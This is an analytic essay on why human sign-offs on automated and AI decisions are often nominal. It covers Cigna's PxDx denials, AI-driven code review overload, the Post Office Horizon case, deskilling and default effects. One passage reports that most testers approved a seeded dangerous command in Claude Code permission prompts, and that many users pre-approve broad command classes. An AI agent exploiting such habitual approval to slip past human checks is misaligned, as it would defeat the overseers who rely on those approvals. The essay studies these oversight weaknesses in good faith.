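The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. When they didn't match, a Cigna doctor had to sign off the denial. Doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents cited in a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

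At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Reviewing each of those claims for two minutes would have taken about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

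One denial was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A letter signed by a Cigna doctor told him that the test wasn't medically necessary. He appealed to Cigna and lost, then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna disputes much of this. Its published reply describes PxDx as simple code-matching that involves no AI or algorithms. It says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it covers. It also says Cigna's doctors have no incentive to deny claims. The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50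 at a time.

Patients have sued Cigna, which called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The judge let part of the case continue because, as Courthouse News reported, Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The ruling didn't settle how long the doctors spent on each claim.

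If the figure is roughly right, most of these doctors approved denials in name only. Nobody can read a procedure, a diagnosis and a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors would have signed a mistaken denial as readily as a correct one. It makes little difference whether PxDx counts as AI, because a doctor can sign without reviewing the case whatever kind of software proposed the denial. Cigna's best defence is that matching codes takes no medical judgment, but in that case the doctor's signature adds little, and a patient who gets a signed letter will reasonably assume that a doctor considered the case.

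There is much less evidence of coercion. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which would put pressure on them if slow doctors were penalized. ProPublica reported no such penalty, and no example of a doctor who thought a denial was wrong but signed it out of fear.

### A target to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

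The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
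| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The benefits officer's 12 refusals fit a similar pattern. People seem to have had time for only so many detailed reviews, and when more work arrived, they gave most of it the quicker response.

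A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add. He and colleagues also found some signs that reviewers were still paying attention. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, though reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects.

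The evidence for coercion is weaker still. The target applied to the people writing code, not to those reviewing it. A slow reviewer would have delayed colleagues' progress toward the target, which could be awkward, but He and colleagues report no penalty for it. The company did without human review for nearly a third of pull requests, which at least made it clear that no person had approved those changes.

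### Approval by habit

The company's records show how many changes people approved, but not whether they read them. One way to find out is to plant an error that nobody paying attention should accept. Anthropic has done this with Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, which traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. The user can refuse any request, and Claude Code sets no deadline for answering.

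Claude Code users rarely refuse permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe.

Better evidence comes from a coding study with a seeded error, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

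Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts in its product with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had none of their own files to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. Developers might be more careful with their own code. The low stakes do less to explain the decline over a session, because they were the same at the start as at the end. But testers who encountered the dangerous command late may have differed from those who encountered it early, for example by working faster.

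Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved the command early in the session. Some may have brought the habit from earlier work with similar tools. Others may have read the command and missed the danger, in which case they made a real but bad decision.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Because they often refuse plans, general deference to AI can't explain the low refusal rate for prompts. Anthropic's explanation is that answering prompts becomes a reflex. A session can produce dozens of them, and they interrupt people who are busy with something else.

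But plans and prompts differ in other ways. Users know best whether a plan fits what they want, but they need technical knowledge to judge a command. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, and it happens before the agent has done much work, whereas rejecting a command may stall a half-finished task. More plans than commands may also deserve rejection. The gap is good evidence that approval depends on what a system asks and how often, but it doesn't show how many prompts people accept unread. Planting an equally obvious error in some of the plans would allow a fairer comparison.

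Many users have arranged to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. For 5% of users the rule covered any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad. Someone who writes such a rule does make a decision, but it covers a whole class of commands and comes before they have seen any of them. In one respect this is better than clicking through every prompt, because a reader of the record has no reason to think that anyone looked at each command.

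People who approve prompts out of habit give nominal approvals, not coerced ones. Extra time would do little for them, since they don't use the time they already have. It seems more promising to ask them less often, and only about things they are likely to have a view on.

People who speed up under a deadline can also keep working quickly after it is gone. In the smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. Those who started without it worked slowly at first, but after a block under time pressure they kept working quickly when it was removed. This may be why the experiment found so little difference between the two conditions. If the same thing happens in offices, an agency that halves the benefits officer's queue shouldn't expect reviews to become twice as long straight away.

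## Can a reviewer refuse when there is no other way to get the decision made?

A shorter form or a smaller queue would give the benefits officer time to refuse every recommendation that looks wrong, but the claim would still need a decision after each refusal. If nobody at the agency can make one without the AI system, the claimant gets nothing. An officer who cares about the claimant may therefore approve a recommendation they think is wrong.

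### How an organisation loses its fallback

An organisation can lose its fallback without deciding to. Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,200 claims a day, and an officer needs 42 minutes to decide one by hand. Each officer can decide ten in a 420-minute day, so the agency employs 120 officers. Once it introduces the AI system, ten officers can review all the recommendations, at 120 each per day.

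At first the agency keeps a separate team to decide refused claims by hand. Managers set its size based on how often officers refuse. Each refusal still takes 15 minutes to write up, and officers who are behind with their queues refuse only three claims a day on average. That makes 30 refusals a day across the agency, which three people can handle. The other 107 officers leave or move to different work.

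Later the agency shortens the form, and officers start refusing all 18 wrong recommendations in each queue, or 180 a day in total. The three-person team still decides only 30 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 150 a day. After 20 working days, 3,000 claims are waiting, which will take the team 100 working days to decide. If an officer refuses a recommendation that day, the claimant will wait nearly five months. The agency had sized the team for the earlier refusal rate, which was low because the form was long, and refusing now harms claimants more than it did before.

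The agency could hire more people, but this gets harder with time. Officers who used to decide claims by hand retire, and their replacements have only ever reviewed recommendations. The agency redesigns the application form to collect only what the AI system uses, so anyone deciding by hand lacks the letters and interview notes that officers used to rely on. It also promises decisions within two days, and landlords start to expect this, so the three weeks that a decision by hand normally took is now too long.

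An officer in this position might approve an award that is £40 a week too low, because the claimant would otherwise have no money for months. Nobody has threatened the officer, who has thought about the case and made a decision, much like the doctor who approved a treatment to spare the patient a delay. But the officer doesn't think the amount is right, and the record will make it look as if they do.

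Having no other way to make the decision matters less if doing nothing is harmless. If the AI recommends stopping a benefit, and payments continue until a reviewer approves it, refusing leaves the claimant no worse off. The pressure to approve is greatest for decisions such as new claims and urgent treatment, where waiting harms the person affected.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

A fallback exists if a refused case reaches someone who has the authority, skill, records and time to decide it differently, soon enough to be of use. The benefits agency would have a fallback if it kept 18 people to decide claims by hand, but not if refused claims stayed undecided.

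With three people, the agency has a fallback mostly on paper. The staff manual describes what happens to a refused claim, but most refused claims don't get a decision in time. A procedure that sends the claim back through the same AI system would also be a fallback on paper. A fallback on paper can be worse than openly having none, because the agency can point to the manual and say its officers were always free to refuse. The British Post Office took a similar position about its branch accounts, long before modern AI.

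### The Post Office's branch accounts

Self-employed sub-postmasters run many of the state-owned Post Office's more than 11,000 branches. In about 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system for sales and accounts. Horizon began to show shortfalls, meaning that a branch seemed to have less money than it should. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters responsible, and about 550 people sued it in a case led by Alan Bates. In *Judgment (No.3) “Common Issues”*, the judge, Fraser (2019), described in detail how sub-postmasters came to sign off figures they disputed.

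Every four or five weeks, a sub-postmaster had to complete a Branch Trading Statement before starting the next trading period. With the old paper accounts, they could investigate a discrepancy themselves, but Horizon didn't give them enough information to trace a shortfall to a particular day or product. Bates, who had experience with IT, realised this in 2000 when he tried to trace his first shortfall. The Post Office eventually wrote off the amount without finding the cause.

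To move on to the next period, sub-postmasters had to choose "accept now", even for amounts they disputed. They could then put off paying by choosing "settle centrally", but the Post Office treated the amount as a debt. Horizon had no option for disputing it. Sub-postmasters could phone a Helpline, but this changed nothing on the statement, so a statement with £3,000 of disputed items looked the same as one the sub-postmaster fully agreed with.

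In principle, the Helpline was a fallback. Pamela Stubbs, who had 27 years' experience in her branch, phoned it many times about shortfalls. It eventually asked if she wanted to report "a dispute", which she thought she had been doing all along. The Post Office promised her MP a full investigation. This seems to have consisted only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", according to a passage by Fraser that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) reproduces. The Post Office suspended Stubbs and locked her out of her branch.

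Some sub-postmasters paid shortfalls out of their own money without believing they owed it. Others went bankrupt or were imprisoned after the Post Office itself prosecuted them. Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report covers the human impact and redress. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reported that the inquiry found about 1,000 people had been wrongly prosecuted and convicted, and a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Post Office chair Nigel Railton says in *We apologise unreservedly* that compensation schemes have paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

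The sub-postmasters' acceptances were only nominal agreement to the figures, because a shortfall stayed on the statement whatever they thought of it. Closing the branch wouldn't have helped either. Under the newer of the two standard contracts, a sub-postmaster who left had to complete a final statement and make good any shortfall. Someone who paid a disputed shortfall, however, did make a decision. Many had put most of their savings into the branch, and some lived on the premises, so fear of losing it could leave them with no acceptable alternative to paying. The claims against the Post Office included duress, but Fraser's judgment didn't rule on that.

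### What the sign-offs meant in law

The Post Office argued that sub-postmasters were its agents, and that agents are bound by the accounts they submit unless they can prove a mistake. If that were right, a sub-postmaster who had chosen "accept now" would owe the money unless they could show what had gone wrong.

Fraser rejected this for every trading period in which the sub-postmaster had contacted the Helpline about a shortfall or other disputed item. The Post Office had told sub-postmasters to use a system that put disputed items in the statement, so it couldn't treat the statement as an account they had freely agreed to. Sub-postmasters also couldn't prove a mistake with the information Horizon gave them. They had not deliberately submitted false accounts either, since they had completed the statements as their contracts required.

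He added two alternatives in case he was wrong. If the statements did count as settled accounts, it would be unconscionable not to reopen them. If sub-postmasters did have to prove that a statement was incorrect, evidence that they had contacted the Helpline would be enough. They wouldn't need to have used particular words, because nobody had told them to use any.

An earlier case shows how a record of acceptance can mislead a court. In 2007 the Post Office won a claim for about £25,800 against a sub-postmaster called Castleton, who represented himself and blamed Horizon for the shortfall. The judge concluded that Horizon had worked properly, partly because Castleton accepted that his entries were accurate. As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had explained to the 2007 judge that Horizon had no separate way to dispute an item. Fraser declined to follow the decision.

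Fraser's own ruling depends on the Post Office's contracts and protects sub-postmasters only for periods in which they told the Helpline. It also left open whether Horizon was faulty. His second judgment, the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), found bugs that could cause shortfalls, according to Wikiwand's *Bates & Others v Post Office Ltd*. The two sides settled after the trial on that question, so the other scheduled trials never took place.

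### Whether skills fade when AI does the work

The sub-postmasters knew how to do accounts but lacked the information they needed. People who work with AI may also lose the skill to work without it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents likewise weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

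A reviewer who loses the skill to judge a case may not notice that a recommendation is wrong. If the organisation loses the skill to decide cases by hand, even a reviewer who notices the error may have nowhere to send the case.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known medical evidence. It studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 began using an AI system on some days to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the effect remained after adjusting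 for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have become less attentive without the AI, but they had also become much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly be chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

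A later literature review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills through AI. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

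| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after using AI. The less experienced doctors may have been improving with practice, which could hide a loss of skill. Some of them also did few examinations in the last phase.

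The two findings can both be true, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would make manual fallbacks more reliable, but both studies followed doctors who had learned the job without AI, and the Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it. We therefore can't infer much from either study about an office where nobody has decided a case by hand for five years, or about new staff who never learned to.

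Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder than evaluating search results, but it doesn't show that the loss of skill is permanent.

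Practice also keeps reviewers skilled but doesn't provide enough staff to handle every refusal. If each of the agency's ten reviewers spent one day in ten deciding claims by hand, together they would decide ten claims a day. The agency would still need a team to handle the other 170 refusals.

### Whether having no alternative is an excuse

On a particular day, a deployer with no fallback may have to act on the AI's decisions. With 3,000 claims waiting, the benefits agency probably should pay some awards that its officers think are too low, because claimants need the money. But this doesn't excuse the agency for getting into that position. Aristotle's sailors were sensible to throw their cargo overboard in a storm. If the captain had overloaded the ship to earn more, that would still be sensible, but the cargo's owners could fairly blame the captain for the loss.

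Fraser's judgment supports a similar view of approvals, although it concerned contracts and accounts rather than a plea of necessity. The Post Office chose a system that made sub-postmasters accept figures they disputed, and Fraser wouldn't let it treat their acceptance as free agreement. By the same reasoning, an agency that gives its officers no workable way to refuse shouldn't be able to cite their approvals as proof that a person checked each decision.

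How much blame the deployer deserves depends on why the fallback disappeared and how long ago. An agency that loses its paper files in a flood has a good excuse for relying on the AI the following month, but a much weaker one two years later. An agency that cut its own staff has a weak excuse from the start if it could have predicted the backlog.

Expense is sometimes a good reason for a deployer not to keep a fallback, but not for this agency, because ten reviewers and a full team of 18 would still be far fewer than the 120 officers it used to employ. A fallback also needn't preserve the old system. Fraser accepted that introducing Horizon piecemeal would have made no sense, but the Post Office could have dropped the paper accounts and still let sub-postmasters mark an item as disputed, with someone to investigate it properly.

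The individual approver usually has a better excuse, because they didn't remove the fallback. An officer who approves a low award to spare the claimant a five-month wait acts reasonably if approving does less harm than leaving the claim undecided. That excuse wouldn't cover an officer who approves a mistaken recommendation to stop a benefit, if refusing would have kept the payments going.

The officer should also tell someone that the award looks wrong, if possible. The sub-postmasters' calls to the Helpline did little for them at the time, but because of those calls the Post Office could not hold them to the statements years later. It would be unfair to expect much more from someone with a full queue and no say over staffing. But a manager who cut the hand-decision team to three and now approves awards remains responsible for that cut, even if it has made approving a low award the best thing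 to do for the claimant.

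## How strongly do defaults push people to accept?

An officer who has time to refuse a recommendation, and somewhere to send a refused claim, is still more likely to accept the recommendation if acceptance is the default. This can happen without any threat, even when refusing takes only a click. Most of the evidence comes from studies of choices about saving, shopping and organ donation. They compare opt-in systems, where people must act to get an option, with opt-out systems, where they get it unless they object.

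### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) explains default effects using earlier work by Dinner and colleagues, who proposed that defaults influence people in three ways.

One reason people accept defaults is that staying with the default takes less effort than leaving it, and the difference can be large. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

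Defaults also work by endorsement, meaning that people take them as advice. A new employee who finds a pension contribution already filled in may assume the employer considers the amount sensible. Defaults have less effect on people who distrust the motives of whoever set them.

The remaining way defaults influence people is through endowment, the sense of already having the default option. Loss aversion then discourages people from choosing an alternative, because they would have to give up the default. In one study, merely labelling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive.

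A benefits system that ticks "accept" in advance could influence an officer in all three ways. Accepting takes less effort, since the officer can move on with one click. The officer may also assume that the agency expects most recommendations to be right. If the screen already shows the claim as "payments end Friday", refusing may feel like reversing a decision instead of making one. Making refusal as quick as acceptance would address only the difference in effort.

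### Organ donation

The best-known example comes from a 2003 article by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which compared European countries' organ donation systems. Jachimowicz and colleagues summarise that the share of people registered as donors was in the high nineties in opt-out countries and only in the tens in opt-in countries. The difference in a form's wording can be as small as "if you want to be a donor" versus "if you don't want to be a donor".

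Those figures count everyone in an opt-out country who has done nothing, so they don't show how many people want to donate or how many organs reach patients. The evidence on donations is mixed. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time. They concluded that donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out systems, and that the default is one influence among many.

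Studies of countries that changed their systems are less encouraging. Countries with opt-out systems may differ from others in ways such as how their hospitals are run, so comparing the same country before and after a change is a fairer test. According to the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation*, a study of Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales found that switching to opt-out did not increase deceased donation. The University of Nottingham reports a larger analysis of 24 countries from 2000 to 2023, in which opt-out policies were associated with a 7% rise in deceased donors, which was not statistically significant, and a 29% fall in living donors.

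An opt-out default changes who is registered as an organ donor, but more sign-ups don't reliably bring more donations, partly because relatives still have a say later. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates* explains that in many countries, even a person's explicit consent is not enough if the family objects.

An AI approval usually has no such later step. If the officer leaves "accept" ticked and submits the form, the claimant's payments stop. A default could therefore affect recorded choices less than it does in organ donation and still affect outcomes more.

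### The average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, in a meta-analysis. They measured the effect of defaults with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The average effect was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

If people's willingness to accept follows a bell curve and the default raises everyone's by 0.68 standard deviations, a 50% acceptance rate would rise to about 75%. The ends of the confidence interval would give about 70% and 80%. This is fairly close to the result in the studies of yes-or-no choices, where the default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

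The same shift has different consequences for right and wrong recommendations. Suppose that, with refusal as the default, the benefits officer would accept 90% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones. With acceptance as the default, those figures would rise to about 98% and 27%. The officer's queue has 102 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, so about five errors would get through each day instead of two, but the officer would refuse only two or three right recommendations instead of ten. An agency that counted all mistakes together would consider the new default an improvement, even though more than twice as many claimants would have an uncorrected error.

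The effect varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a particular default.

Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each study's design would activate each route. Effects were larger where the default seemed like an endorsement or the status quo, though the status quo result was weaker in a stricter analysis. Ease made no significant difference, but few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to leave the default, so this doesn't show that effort is unimportant. Many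 real systems do vary it, as Chile did.

The analysis also left out studies that compared a default only with a forced choice. Many AI approval steps already require an answer, so an agency that replaces a blank form with a pre-ticked one moves from a forced choice to a default. The effect of that change may well be smaller than 0.68, which was found by comparing acceptance by default with refusal by default.

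### The dispute about nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that influences people without removing any options. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 447 effects from many kinds of nudges and found an average *d* of 0.43. Other researchers quickly challenged the meta-analysis because of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

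*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of how publication bias might work. It estimated an average effect of 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12. An effect of 0.12 would raise acceptance from 50% to only about 55%.

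But the range around 0.12 ran from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence on this group undecided. The group also includes other changes, such as altering portion sizes. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the typical default has an effect as large as 0.68, but it doesn't show that defaults don't work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also put the average near zero but treated defaults as an exception.

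In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) object to both the original average and the corrected ones. Among the studies of food choices, they looked at the ones with the largest and smallest effects. In one, people ate more pasta when a cafeteria served them 50% more of it (*d* = 3.08). In the other, people chose vegetarian dishes less often when an imaginary restaurant listed them in a separate section (*d* = −0.24). A restaurant owner would learn nothing useful about either change from an average of the two.

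They think some nudges obviously work, and give defaults as an example. They also point out that publication bias could run the other way for defaults, since researchers may not bother to test an effect everyone already expects. In their view, a deployer should ignore the averages and look for studies of defaults like its own. The objection also applies, less forcefully, to the figure of 0.68. The studies behind that figure all compare opt-in with opt-out, but they include choices as different as medical care and carbon offsets.

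The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reanalysis on the research-methods blog Replication Index. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The models that put the average near zero assume that true effects are spread evenly on both sides of that average, which implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire and that most of those results were never published. The blog suggests another explanation, in which most nudges do little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published results alone can't show which explanation is right.

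The blog estimated an average effect of 0.37 from only the positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. An average of positive results will almost always be positive, so this estimate does not replace 0.43 or 0.04. It indicates how much nudges do when they work as intended, not how often they work.

The blog's explanation, that studies with small effects went unpublished, seems much more plausible than a large number of unpublished studies in which defaults backfired. An opt-out system makes one option effortless, which would probably not often drive people away from it unless they distrusted whoever set it up. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for missing studies, and their test suggested that the missing ones had larger effects, but such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults probably raise acceptance in most settings, but the true average effect may be well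 below 0.68.

### What happens to automatic saving over time

The effect of a default can also shrink over time. Many American employers enrol staff automatically in a 401(k), a workplace retirement plan. This raises participation sharply at first, but workers who aren't enrolled automatically partly catch up. In a chart from NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25% of workers hired before automatic enrolment were participating after one month, and about 80% after 20 months.

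*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic enrolment raised employees' long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Employees often leave a firm before they are entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they go. Some firms also raise the contribution rate each year by default, which added 0.2% of income, but many employees opt out. A draft from July 2024, quoted by Laibson and Beshears (2024), reported that only 39% of employees with that default accepted the first increase.

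Earlier estimates had been much higher. For firms that introduced both defaults together, *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports a gain in saving of 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions but 0.8% based on employees' actual behaviour.

Savers can correct a default they dislike because they see it on every payslip and the money is theirs. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation usually doesn't see the case again. The claimant may appeal, but few people do, judging by Cigna's estimate for PxDx. So the fact that the effect of defaults on savings fades is weak grounds for expecting their effect on approvals to fade.

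### How much evidence people ask for

Many AI systems have no default in the strict sense, because nothing happens until the reviewer chooses. But a recommendation can still change how much evidence the reviewer wants before choosing a particular answer.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how much evidence a person requires from how skilled they are. Suppose two officers each check 200 people for benefit fraud, of whom 100 are guilty. The strict officer requires stronger evidence than the lenient one before finding anyone guilty.

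| Officer | Guilty people found | Innocent people found guilty | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Lenient | 90 | 30 | 40 |

The theory measures skill as *d′* = Z(H) − Z(F) and the evidence threshold as *c* = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the share of guilty people found guilty, F is the share of innocent people found guilty, and Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Both officers have a *d′* of 1.81, so they are equally good at telling the guilty from the innocent. But *c* is 0.38 for the strict officer and −0.38 for the lenient one. They are right equally often, but the lenient officer finds three times as many innocent people guilty.

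Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this kind of shift in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI help. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group got similar tools but no recommendation.

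The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the evidence threshold was lower in all three groups that saw recommendations than in the group without AI. It was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explained one. If skill stayed the same, a drop of 0.34 would raise a false-positive rate of 10% to about 17%. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold that did not differ significantly from that of the group without AI. However, it took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for the group with a plain recommendation.

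Each person did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten more without it. Between the two halves, thresholds fell further among people who had a recommendation, with or without an explanation. A deployer might miss this drift if it tested its reviewers only on their first day, and might miss the whole effect if it measured only accuracy.

The refusal threshold in the earlier model depended on what a reviewer stood to lose. Benk and Miller's participants faced no penalty for disagreeing, so something else must have lowered their threshold. But the experiment doesn't show that they accepted more bad advice. Their threshold reflects how readily they said a theme was present, and the AI could also advise that it was absent. People without AI help were quite reluctant to report a theme, so a lower threshold may have brought some participants closer to a sensible one. Whether such a shift does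 harm depends on whether missing a theme is worse than wrongly reporting one.

Benk and Miller say that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowing more about the task went with greater skill but not with a different threshold. All the participants were laypeople, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about professionals. The mammogram study described earlier is better evidence. Experience helped those radiologists a good deal but fell far short of protecting them. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

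Recommendations may also discourage people from admitting they are unsure. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who saw AI advice were much less likely to withhold judgment, whether or not money depended on the answer. A reviewer who can pass difficult cases to a colleague might therefore do so less often after seeing a recommendation.

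The order of information matters too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they came before the reviews themselves. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion. This suggests that someone reviewing an AI decision would be harder to sway if they opened the file before seeing the AI's recommendation, which fits the evidence on people who answer before seeing the AI's advice.

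### Answers that the AI has already filled in

Accepting a pre-filled answer takes a click, while correcting it means working out the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how much that extra work matters by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, and the others also had to enter the right ones.

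People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer figures that were already right, so their overall accuracy was no worse, and in a simple comparison it was slightly better (68% against 66%). The effect on errors was small, but it supports the idea that effort matters in checking AI output, which the general research on defaults couldn't confirm. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

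The type of mistake the AI made mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. People who were more sceptical of AI also caught more errors, so approvals from two reviewers who see the same screen may differ considerably in value.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors in India answer patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI's draft. The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly.

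The doctors corrected some plain mistakes, such as a draft telling a patient that no needle goes into the eye, but they let smaller disagreements stand. One draft said patients could wash their hair after a week. A doctor who would have said two weeks left it unchanged, explaining, "I edited only where there was strong disagreement." This was a genuine approval, since the doctor read the draft and would have changed a serious error. But a patient would have been wrong to assume that the doctor would have given the same advice without the draft.

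Effort probably played a part. Doctors spent about 50 seconds on a draft they edited, about as long as on an answer from scratch. They averaged 28 seconds across all drafts, which implies about 21 seconds for those they left unchanged. Leaving a draft unchanged saved about half a minute per question.

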